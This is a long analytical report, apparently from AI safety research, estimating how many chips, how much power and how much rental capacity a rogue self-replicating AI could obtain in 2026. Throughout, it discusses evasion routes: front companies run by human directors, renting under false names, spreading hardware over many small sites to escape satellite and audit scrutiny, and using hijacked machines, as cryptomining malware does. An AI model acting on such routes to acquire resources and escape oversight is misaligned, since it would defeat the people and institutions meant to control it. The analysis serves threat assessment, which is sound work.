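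If an AI starts with no chips and receives a fixed share of each year's production, its share of the total stock approaches that figure but never exceeds it. With 1% of production and a stock that grows 3.3-fold a year, it would hold 0.70% of the stock after one year, 0.91% after two and 0.97% after three. To hold 5% after one year, it would need about 7% of the world's new chips, or about 8% if the stock grew 2.5-fold. For comparison, Anthropic was using about 7% of the running stock at the end of 2025.

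### Where a newcomer's chips come from

Over the next two years or so, chip factories can increase output only slightly in response to a large new buyer, so nearly every accelerator the AI gets is one that somebody else would have had. Nvidia made a similar trade-off between customers in March 2026. When it was unclear whether China would get the H200s it wanted, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity for them to Rubin chips for American customers, CNAS reports. Switching to an older chip such as the H200 would not avoid the shortage, because it also needs TSMC's wafers, HBM and packaging.

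Some buyers have obtained chips without a place in the order queue. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of all H100e sold. The smuggling took years and many intermediaries, and it did not increase world chip production.

The same limit applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares of the stock have been growing. Epoch AI concludes that this growth can continue only if chip production speeds up, which would take dramatic changes in the economy because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

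These limits don't hinder an AI while it is small. Factories were making roughly 3 million H100e a month in autumn 2026, so an AI that wanted 10,000 would need a third of 1% of one month's output. The AI in the earlier example, which starts with 1,000 H100e and doubles its holding every month, needs another 128,000 in the eighth month, still less than 3% of that month's output. In the fifteenth month it needs about 16 million more, while the factories make about 9 million. By then it could keep doubling every month only by taking over chips that other people were already using.

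## How fast electricity and data centres can be added

An accelerator is useless until somebody installs it in a building with enough electricity and cooling to run it. A company or a rogue AI would need more than a gigawatt to run a million new chips at once. That is the output of a large power station, and few places have that much to spare.

### From a chip's rating to a site's demand

As a rule of thumb, a data centre draws about twice the total rated power of its accelerators. Epoch AI gives more detailed figures for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer GB200.

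| Power per chip | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| With its share of the server | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| With the network and other computing equipment | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| With cooling and the rest of the building | 1,740–2,030 W | 2,510–2,930 W |
| Whole site, per H100e | 1,740–2,030 W | 990–1,160 W |

The rest of the building adds 20% to 40% to the power drawn by the computing equipment, based on Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Doubling a chip's rated power therefore underestimates the power needed at the site, slightly for the GB200 and clearly for the H100. A thousand H100s need 1.7 to 2 megawatts at the site, rather than the 1.4 megawatts that doubling gives.

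OpenAI's disclosures give a figure for a whole fleet. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was running 1.74 million H100e:

1.9 GW ÷ 1.74 million H100e ≈ 1.1 kW per H100e

Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from the power, so this isn't an independent measurement. However, its estimate from OpenAI's cloud bill gives a similar figure of about 1.2 kW. The 1.9 gigawatts probably covers only the computing equipment (Epoch AI puts the chance at 90%), so the whole site would need 20% to 40% more power.

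| Holding | Computing equipment | Whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 160 H100e | 175 kW | 210–245 kW |
| 10,000 H100e | 11 MW | 13–15 MW |
| 200,000 H100e | 220 MW | 260–310 MW |
| 1 million H100e | 1.1 GW | 1.3–1.5 GW |

The smallest of these holdings is twenty servers with eight H100s each, enough to run about ten copies of a model with 1 TB of weights.

Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis runs an estimated 1.11 million H100 equivalents on 946 megawatts, or about 0.85 kW each (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026). Another Epoch AI listing puts the total at 1.475 million, which would lower the power per H100 equivalent. An AI that couldn't get more electricity could therefore still grow by replacing its chips. Replacing H100s with GB200s would give it about 75% more computing capacity from the same supply.

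### How much electricity there is

One gigawatt running all year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, which compiles energy statistics for its member governments. This was 17% more than the year before, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. Consumption at data centres built for AI grew by 50%.

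The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, almost the same as the 945 TWh in its earlier *Energy demand from AI*. That would be about 3% of the world's electricity, which implies a world total of around 32,000 TWh.

Even an enormous rogue AI would use little of the world's electricity. In autumn 2026, the world had the equivalent of perhaps 35 million H100 chips running. Running them all at full power all year would use about 440 TWh, including cooling, or roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. An AI with a third of them would use about 0.5%, so it would run out of chips to take long before it ran out of electricity.

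Electricity has to be available where the chips are, soon after they arrive. Chip factories were making about 3 million H100e a month in autumn 2026. At 0.85 kW each, these need about 2.5 gigawatts of new supply every month for the computing equipment alone, equivalent to adding nearly three sites the size of Colossus 2. Energy therefore limits how fast an AI could grow much more than how big it could eventually get.

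### Waiting for power

The IEA estimates that a data centre can be running in two to three years, and Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two. The equipment that supplies their power often takes longer. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA, which warned in 2025 that about 20% of planned data-centre projects were at risk of delay.

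Connecting 100 megawatts to the grid in Northern Virginia, the main American hub for data centres, takes about seven years, according to IEA figures in Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn*, a Vietnamese news report. Building a new power plant to avoid the wait is also slow. The median American project took more than five years from application to operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Most projects that apply are never built.

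Electrical equipment is also scarce. *The IEA Weighs in*, a review of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report by someone who advised on its 2025 report, gives waits of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. High-voltage circuit breakers took 125 weeks to arrive in late 2025, up from 77 in 2023, according to a consultancy's figures in ColoradoBiz. Manufacturers are adding capacity cautiously, much as TSMC did after the pandemic.

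Developers can add power somewhat faster by spending more. Utility Dive reports that the average price of a gas turbine rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. At the higher price, a gigawatt of turbines costs $3 billion, less than a tenth of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 has cost. A developer who already has the chips can easily afford to overpay for power, but only if turbines are available.

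Some data centre developers generate electricity with old aircraft engines. ProEnergy, an American company, rebuilds jet engines from retired Boeing airliners into generators of up to 50 megawatts each. Soha reports that SpaceXAI has installed eight of these generators, and that an analyst at Rystad Energy thinks a data centre using them can be running within 24 months.

The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas plant has to build 30% to 70% extra capacity to allow for breakdowns and swings in demand. The agency doubts that generating power on site is reliably faster for large data centres, since turbines are also in short supply. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*.

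### Colossus 2

The Colossus 2 data centre shows how fast a very rich company can build when it doesn't wait for a grid connection. Workers began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025. Epoch AI has used satellite images and the company's stock-market filing to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | Computing equipment | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e |
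| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 H100e |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 H100e |

The company got this speed by placing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in April 2026, arguing that the turbines lacked the required air permits. The company replied that they were exempt because they were mobile. On 30 October a federal judge rejected that argument and let the case go ahead, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. By then the turbines had been powering the site for about a year.

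The fines at stake were also small. Mississippi's environmental regulator sought about $6.1 million because the company had started work at three sites before getting a permit for it, according to *Spam и Gun Range*, a Russian report by ServerNews. That is less than 0.02% of what Colossus 2 has cost.

Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in September 2026, but by November Epoch AI ranked it second, behind the site of about 1,037 megawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Colossus 2 has since joined the public grid. Elon Musk says the connection will supply almost a gigawatt, but the utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, has not confirmed this (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). SpaceXAI has announced two more sites nearby, with about 420,000 accelerators between them. One is a converted warehouse.

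SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 added about 240,000 H100e a month between April and June 2026. An AI that built its own sites, started with 1,000 H100e and doubled every month would need to add 256,000 in the ninth month, a faster rate than SpaceXAI achieved in its fastest ten weeks. Chip production wouldn't stop the same AI until about the fifteenth month. It could build several sites at once, but it would have to start building them many months earlier, when it had only a few thousand chips and far less money. An AI that moved into other people's data centres wouldn't be limited by construction speed.

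### The Texas pause

Texas has been one of the easier places in America to build, but so many developers applied that the state paused data centre connections to the grid while it checked who the applicants were. Requests from large users to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 a year later. By August 2026 they exceeded 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, 91 gigawatts.

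On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project in the queue. ERCOT suspended its first group study of large new users and stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres.

Texas officials began issuing permits again on 16 November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. Until ERCOT lifts its pause, a developer may have permission to build but no grid power.

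The queue greatly overstates how much anyone will build. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier, and excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from the study. The chair of the utility commission had already predicted that much of the demand would never come to Texas. Developers often apply in several places for a project they mean to build once, and the extra applications delay projects that will be built.

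The audit would make it harder for a rogue AI to hide behind a front company. Developers must document everyone who owns or controls a project, along with its expected use of power and water, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Sites that generate all their own power may be exempt from the audit. Sites under 75 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 50,000 to 70,000 H100e, are apparently exempt from ERCOT's halt on sites starting up.

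### Whether power is the real bottleneck

Experts disagree about whether power limits the growth of AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls power the main technological barrier to building in the United States. It estimates that AI data centres worldwide could need over 130 gigawatts more by 2030, while American generation is forecast to grow by only 30 gigawatts. Because the first figure is global, the gap shows only that the United States can't host all the growth, and leaves open whether other countries could host the rest. But individual projects do fail for lack of power. According to Soha, Microsoft pulled out as the main tenant of a planned data centre at Loughton, in England, in October 2026 after the local power company said it couldn't supply enough power before the 2030s.

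*The IEA Weighs in*, however, notes that energy is likely to make up only about 20% of capital spending on data centres through 2030, and that data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand. The IEA lists shortages of memory and chip-making capacity alongside the shortage of grid connections. Its satellite tracking shows that the capacity of AI-focused data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which suggests that power shortages have not halted construction.

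The best evidence that chips were the tighter limit in 2026 is that buyers were still competing for them. If developers had nowhere to plug in their accelerators, they would stop ordering more, and unused chips would pile up. Instead TSMC was turning away some of its biggest customers, and CoreWeave's installation time had fallen from about three months to weeks. (Buyers do order chips ahead of their buildings, so a glut could take a while to show.)

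Power could easily become a tighter limit than chip production soon. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, makers will have sold more than 120 million H100e by the end of 2027. At 0.85 kW each, running all year, these would use about 900 TWh before cooling, nearly as much as the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2030. Chips don't run at full power all the time, and the next generations will need less power per H100e, but that probably doesn't close the whole gap with the IEA's projection, so either chip sales will slow or the projection is too low.

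A power shortage wouldn't necessarily hurt a rogue AI. Unlike a chip shortage, it could leave owners with chips they had no power to run. The price of those chips would probably fall, and an AI with many small sites and a little spare electricity at each could buy them.

### Which holdings need a new site

An installation of 160 H100e needs about as much electricity as a large supermarket, and many commercial buildings already have a supply of that size. A single rack of 72 GB200s would provide that much computing power. An ordinary office couldn't house such a rack, though. The IEA notes that one rack in an advanced AI data centre can weigh more than a pick-up truck and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Older servers spread over a larger room are easier to house.

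An AI running on 10,000 H100e would need 13 to 15 megawatts, which it could get in part of an existing data centre or in a factory with a strong grid connection. The utility would have a contract with whoever paid the bill, but no particular reason to ask what the computers were doing.

To run 200,000 H100e in one place, the AI would need a site of 260 to 310 megawatts, which outsiders would notice. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 21 large data centres being built in America, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Local opposition is growing, and voters across the country rejected data-centre projects in the November 2026 elections (Harress 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

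Satellite images also help to check a data centre's cooling and power equipment. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but Epoch AI counted its cooling equipment in satellite images and found enough for only 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Campaigners believed the site had 33 turbines when they sued over them. The regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from May.

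Anyone who can see the site's gas pipeline data can also estimate roughly how much computing is going on inside. Gas deliveries had reached about 300,000 million British thermal units a day by late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pipeline feeding xAI’s Colossus 2 data center vents 219 tonnes*. That is equivalent to 3.7 gigawatts of heat. If the turbines turn a third of it into electricity, they produce about 1.2 gigawatts, which is close to what 946 megawatts of computing equipment would need with cooling.

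All of this depends on the hardware being in one place. If an AI spread 200,000 H100e evenly over a hundred sites, each site would need only about 3 megawatts. Epoch AI says data centres under 100 megawatts are harder to find and may together use a significant amount of power. The 86 large sites it was tracking in September 2026 held less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

Seeing a building from above also does not reveal who is using the chips inside. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, use some of them too. Outsiders know this from company announcements and filings. If a rogue AI rented a few thousand of the same chips under a false name, the building would look the same from above.

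## What an unhunted AI could rent or buy

The simplest way for a rogue AI to get chips is to pay for them. How many it can get depends on how much money it has and whether anyone has chips to rent or sell.

### What the money buys

In March 2026 an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). That was almost 40% more than the previous October's price of $1.70. At $2.35 an hour, an H100 rents for about $20,600 a year, so $1 billion a year would rent about 48,600 of them, or 0.24% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Renting 5% of that stock would cost $20.6 billion a year.

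Both the price and the stock have risen since. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but $2.74 is plausible because SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April. For the newer B200, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 an hour in late November, which deserves less weight than the price of completed rentals. If a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the GB200, its implied price is about $3.81 an hour per H100e.

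| Price used | Per H100e per hour | What $1 billion a year rents | Share of stock | Yearly cost of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year H100 contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 48,600 H100e | 0.24% of 20 million | $20.6 billion |
| Completed H100 rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | 41,700 H100e | 0.12% of 35 million | $42 billion |
| Advertised H100 rates, October 2026 | $3.53 | 32,300 H100e | 0.09% of 35 million | $54 billion |
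| B200 implied price, November 2026 | $3.81 | 30,000 H100e | 0.09% of 35 million | $58 billion |

A billion dollars now rents about half the share of the world's computing capacity that it did in March, mostly because total capacity has grown so much.

The H100 price probably understates what a rogue AI would pay. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents had risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200 since January. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having better memory, so renters are evidently paying a lot for memory, which an AI running copies of a large model would also need.

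There also aren't enough H100s. Five percent of the running stock is about 1.75 million H100 equivalents, and Nvidia had shipped only about 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025. An AI that wanted 5% would have to rent many newer chips at the prices charged for those chips.

### A large buyer raises its own prices

The figures above assume that the AI can rent any number of chips at today's price. But chip factories can't respond quickly to a new buyer, so the price has to rise until other renters give up the capacity the AI wants. If the AI takes a fraction s of the rental market, a simple formula gives the new price:

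new price = old price × (1 − s)^(−1/e)

Here e is the elasticity of demand. If e is 0.5, a 1% rise in price makes other renters rent about 0.5% less. Nobody has measured e for AI chips, but SemiAnalysis describes demand as relatively inelastic for now, because businesses think AI tools are worth many times what they cost.

Suppose ordinary renters, as opposed to the leading developers, use 12 million H100e, about a third of what is running. This is a guess, since no one publishes the figure. An AI that wanted 5% of the world's stock, or 1.75 million H100e, would have to displace about 15% of that use. With e at 0.5, the price would rise by 37%, and the AI would pay $58 billion a year instead of $42 billion. With e at 0.25, it would pay $79 billion. An AI that spent only $1 billion a year would take about a third of 1% of this market and raise prices by little more than 1%.

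Large buyers have already pushed up GPU prices. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic most likely caused the rise of about 30% in hourly GPU prices in the first months of 2026.

### Finding anything to rent

Much of the rental market belongs to neoclouds, specialist companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that buy accelerators and rent them out. A customer can rent by the hour on demand or sign a contract for months or years. On-demand rental would suit a rogue AI best, since it requires the least commitment and providers usually ask the fewest questions.

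On-demand GPU capacity had sold out by February 2026. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, a very small order, half the providers it asked had none. Customers with on-demand machines were keeping them, and some were subletting parts of their clusters. By early April, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

The shortage had not eased by autumn. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a September review of cloud companies, write that "GPU supply has gone to zero". This is exaggerated, since people were still completing rentals in October, but machines with a listed price are often unavailable. According to Ko, in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*, a sales executive at Nebius told CNBC in October that he expected to sell all the capacity due to open in 2027. He thought 2028 might be similar, though he has an obvious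 interest in customers believing this.

Offering more money doesn't always help. In September a customer in China offered 18% above the top of the usual price range to rent H100 servers for three months, but no supplier had any, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*.

Little computing capacity is free to rent because cloud companies borrow most of the money for their chips, and lenders want proof that someone will rent the machines. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that lenders require a contract or guarantee, usually for five years, from a hyperscaler with a good credit rating. A neocloud therefore has to find its main customer before it can buy the chips, and that customer is generally a hyperscaler or a large AI developer. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the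 contract and rents the machines on to a developer.

The leading developers are also renewing their contracts for older chips. SemiAnalysis found that they were extending rentals of H100s and H200s, in some cases until 2028, at the price agreed two or three years earlier. Without these renewals, the chips would have become available to smaller customers.

If the 12 million H100e in the example above are on contracts that last two years on average, about 6 million come up for renewal each year. If tenants renew four-fifths of those, 1.2 million, or about 3% of the running stock, become available to new customers. An AI that competed with start-ups and research groups and won a tenth of this capacity would gain 0.3% of the running stock in a year. These figures are guesses, and the AI could also bid for newly built capacity, but they show how a large rental market can have little capacity available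 to new customers.

This could change quickly. In 2025 neoclouds competed for customers, and most observers expected rents to keep falling. Investors now worry about neoclouds' debts, and Ko reports that CoreWeave's borrowing costs have jumped. If a few large neoclouds went bankrupt, or demand for AI fell, their machines would go to whoever could pay, and an AI with cash would do much better than in a boom.

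### Customers without a history

In 2026, providers with more customers than machines have been choosing those who commit for longer and pay more in advance. By July, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals, and some demanded the full price up front.

A rogue AI has no credit rating, no accounts and no legal standing to sign a contract, so it would need a company with human directors to sign for it. Paying everything in advance would remove the provider's main worry about a new customer, that it will stop paying, but wouldn't get the AI the low prices that large developers pay. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the yearly price per megawatt at about $40 million for contracts of three to six months and $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year contracts. A company that can't credibly promise to be there in five years therefore pays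 two to four times as much. At 0.85 to 1.1 kW per H100e, the short contracts cost $34,000 to $44,000 a year per H100e, well above the H100 price used earlier.

Chinese AI companies show what happens to well-funded customers whom suppliers have reason to avoid. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to firms outside China. Someone proposed that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, pay 30% to 50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer would. Even so, Tencent has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia. If these are Blackwell chips, that is about 250,000 H100e, or 0.7% of the running stock. Suppliers' reluctance has raised the price but has not kept Chinese companies from getting chips, at least when the customer is as well known as Tencent.

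Nvidia may make it easier for unknown customers to rent chips. It has begun to guarantee neoclouds a minimum income for about six years, in exchange for a share of anything they earn above it. A lender can then rely on Nvidia's credit rating, and the neocloud can rent to anyone for any length of time. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia wants more small customers so that it depends less on a few giants, several of which design their own chips. The programme is meant for start-ups, but it would also help a rogue AI's front company, because the lender no longer has to scrutinise the tenants.

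### Earning the rent

An AI that rents an H100 for $2.74 an hour has to earn more than that with it, or it will have to rent less computing power. It may not need to commit crimes to do so. A comment on *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* suggests it could do freelance work or sell software subscriptions, which would be a lot harder to detect than crime.

Competition would probably take much of a rogue AI's profit. Ordinary companies can also run AI agents that do paid work, and can do so openly. As more of them do, the price of the work falls or the rent on chips rises, until a typical company barely covers its costs. A rogue AI would have no shareholders or researchers to pay, but it would probably run an older model and pay more for its chips.

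Suppose it manages anyway, and its chips earn 50% more than their rent. If it pays in advance and spends everything it earns on the next period's rent, then

capacity next period = capacity now × (revenue ÷ rent)

If an AI with a 50% margin pays for capacity a month in advance, its capacity grows 1.5-fold a month, or about 130-fold a year. If it has to pay a year in advance, its capacity grows only 1.5-fold a year, or about 2.4-fold if it signs new one-year contracts as the money comes in. The world's stock has been growing at least that fast, so the AI could still lose share.

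The usual advance payment is closer to 25%, which would put the AI's growth between these extremes. Payment terms can matter more than the price. An AI that had to pay a year ahead would grow faster if it could find a lender or an investor, but either would want to know who they were dealing with.

### Buying chips instead

Buying is cheaper than renting for anyone who intends to keep the chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and could bring in $40 billion a year, according to Cape Fear Advisors. On those figures, fifteen months of rent at short-contract prices would cost as much as building the site. An AI that bought would also have no landlord who could end its contract.

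But a large buyer has to wait for chips and for a building with enough power, while a smaller one can look for chips that other people already have. In the same week that the three-month request in China failed, about 100 complete H100 servers left a bonded warehouse in Hong Kong, according to Shanghai Metals Market. The sellers wanted full payment before anyone moved the servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, that was about 800 H100s, or about 0.002% of the world's running stock.

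Prices in such sales can get very high when the buyer has few other choices. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, sold for $2.8 million in China in the autumn. A rogue AI that nobody was looking for shouldn't have to pay that much, because in most countries no export control would apply to its front company. It would pay closer to the Chinese price if sellers began to refuse it.

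Shops sell gaming and workstation cards to anyone, so an AI could collect a few thousand without much trouble, but it would not find millions that nobody else wanted. Chinese companies have turned to the same cards as an alternative, and bought more than a million of them in 2026. They have also ordered over 6 million of one workstation card that complies with American export rules, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. These cards are mostly useful for simpler parts of AI work.

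### How OpenAI got its chips

OpenAI is the best-documented example of fast growth by legitimate means. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power OpenAI used grew 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

OpenAI more than quadrupled its computing in 2025, but its share of the world's AI capacity grew by only about half, because the rest of the world was buying chips too. At the end of 2024 it was using the equivalent of about 6% of all the AI capacity ever sold, and a year later about 9%. (Its share of running chips was higher, at 10% to 15%.)

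OpenAI did this with money from investors and around a billion users, and its cloud bill was about $16 billion in 2025. Its president has testified that it would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. It began with Microsoft and later added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. These companies each bought chips and put up buildings partly because OpenAI had promised to rent them, and none would have made such plans for an unknown customer.

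Anthropic's growth shows that a company's revenue can grow faster than its supply of chips. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, while its spending on computing was reportedly due to rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. To get capacity quickly, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is more than it spent on computing in all of 2025.

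OpenAI's record is a better guide to a rogue AI's later growth than to its first few thousand chips. Once a customer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, its suppliers have to plan around its orders, and it can't grow much faster than they can build.

### What a front company could have

An AI could work through companies that, at least on paper, humans own and run. Those humans might know they were working for an AI, or they might think they had an unusually capable remote colleague. If nobody is hunting the AI, such a company could get most of the kinds of resources OpenAI has, to some degree.

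Contracts are the easiest part, because any registered company can sign them. The AI could also earn revenue if its work is good enough, and customers who buy software rarely ask who wrote it. Partners are harder to get. A neocloud will deal with a small company that pays in advance, but the large contracts that SemiAnalysis describes start at 50 to 100 megawatts, enough for 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or very roughly 60,000 to 120,000 H100e. A provider committing that much to one tenant for five years will want to meet the tenant's managers and see its accounts.

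Outside investors would look even more closely. They might put a few million dollars into a company after a few meetings, and AI start-ups have raised far more on a founder's reputation, but that requires a founder who has one. Raising billions also attracts scrutiny from journalists, competitors and former employees, who may work out what is going on even if no one is hunting for a rogue AI.

An AI could avoid some of this by splitting itself among many companies. Each would be too small to attract attention, and losing one wouldn't expose the rest. However, each would need its own staff, customers and records, and would be too small for the long contracts that make capacity cheap. A hundred companies with 4,000 H100e each would hold just over 1% of the stock. At short-contract prices, they would together pay $14 billion to $18 billion a year.

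Splitting the hardware needn't stop the AI from running a large model. Take a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each and using a quarter of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It fits on twenty servers of eight H100s, with each server running one-twentieth of the model and passing its results to the next. If each result takes 32 kilobytes, an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte a second can pass on about 30,000 tokens a second, or perhaps 15,000 in practice. Each server then does

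2 × 10 trillion ÷ 4 ÷ 20 = 250 billion operations per token,

so 15,000 tokens a second keep it at 20% to 25% of its peak speed. That is respectable. The twenty servers do have to be close together, but 160 chips in one building is a much smaller order than the ones that suppliers plan around.

### The 5% question

AI safety researchers debated in 2024 how much of a threat a self-replicating AI would be. One of their main disagreements was over how much computing it could get. Sceptics argued that such an AI would live on the fringes of society, constantly avoiding attempts to shut it down while trying to keep up with leading developers that had far more chips. Once it was spending serious money, it would also have to deceive the police and anyone else who investigated. The sceptics thought governments could fairly easily stop it from paying for computing, though they might struggle to stop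 it from committing crimes.

Others replied that nobody tracks where a great many GPUs are, and that people could rent or buy some of them with hardly any identity checks. An AI divided into dozens or hundreds of independent groups might survive even a determined search, as some insurgencies and criminal hacking networks have. But the argument was only about survival, and the researcher who made it most fully said he wasn't claiming that rogue AIs could get 5% or more of all GPUs, or as many as a well-funded legitimate company. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that this would get easier as suppliers took more care over who received new chips.

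He declined to claim 5% but did not rule it out, and he was describing a world where people resist the AI. If nobody resists, the sceptics' point about police attention no longer applies. The AI would still face the cost of the chips, the shortage, and the questions that suppliers ask any large customer.

The table gives rough estimates of what an unhunted AI could rent under those conditions in autumn 2026. The first row assumes 64 H100s from each of the 34 providers whose advertised rates EconoTimes reported. The ranges in the next two rows run from short-contract prices to the price of completed H100 rentals. The last row allows for the AI's own effect on prices.

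| Renter | Capacity | Share of 35 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Small accounts at 34 providers | about 2,200 H100e | 0.006% |
| Companies spending $1 billion a year | 23,000–42,000 H100e | 0.07–0.12% |
| Companies spending $10 billion a year | 230,000–420,000 H100e | 0.7–1.2% |
| A company spending $42–79 billion a year | 1.75 million H100e | 5% |

The first row looks achievable for an AI with modest skills and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, though in the present shortage it might take months. The second would take one or more successful businesses. The third would require spending about as much on chips as Anthropic's entire annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The last would require about as much money as OpenAI plans to spend this year, or more, and a company of that size probably could not hide for long who really managed it.

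An AI that nobody is hunting could therefore reach 5% in principle, but one that starts small and has to earn the money it spends probably couldn't. Its budget and the limited supply available to rent or buy would most likely keep it well under 1% for its first few years.

Even rapid growth may not change that. Suppose an AI starts with an income of $10 million a year and increases it tenfold every year, as Anthropic did in 2025. After three years it makes $10 billion a year. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will have reached about 550 million H100e by then. Even if each dollar then rents 2.2 times as much computing as it does now, in line with the usual 30% yearly improvement in chips, the AI could rent about 900,000 H100e. That is less than 0.2% of the stock, but more chips than Anthropic was using in the summer of 2025.

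## What it could hold without paying

An AI that used other people's hardware without permission wouldn't need billions of dollars to rent it. Nobody has counted how many accelerators are used this way today, but researchers have measured other hardware that was outside the control of its owners or the law. In those cases, the largest single operation held about 1% of the total or less, and all the operations together held a few percent.

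### Infected computers

The best measurement comes from Monero, a digital currency. Computers earn new coins by doing certain calculations, called mining, roughly in proportion to how much computing each contributes. Criminals put mining programs on other people's computers and collect the coins, so their share of all the coins is a fair estimate of their share of the computing power used for mining.

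*A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019) puts that share at 4.37% at least. The researchers collected 4.5 million malware samples, found about a million that mined cryptocurrency, and searched those for the accounts that would receive the coins. Most miners work through pools, which combine the efforts of many computers and divide the reward. Many pools publish their payments to each account, so the researchers could add them up. They found that 2,235 campaigns had earned about 741,000 coins, worth around $58 million, by April 2019. The true share is probably higher, because one popular pool publishes no payments and the study leaves out mining through web browsers.

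A rogue AI would be one operator, so the largest campaign is a better comparison than all 2,235 together. That campaign earned about 164,000 coins, a little under 1% of the Monero in circulation. Its share while it was running must have been higher, because the total includes coins mined from 2014 onward and the campaign started in 2016. Nine in ten campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins.

Hardly anyone was pursuing these criminals. Some campaigns ran for more than four years, which the researchers blame on too little attention from the antivirus industry. They reported the largest campaign to the main pools, which banned two of its accounts. Those accounts had received work from more than 13,000 internet addresses.

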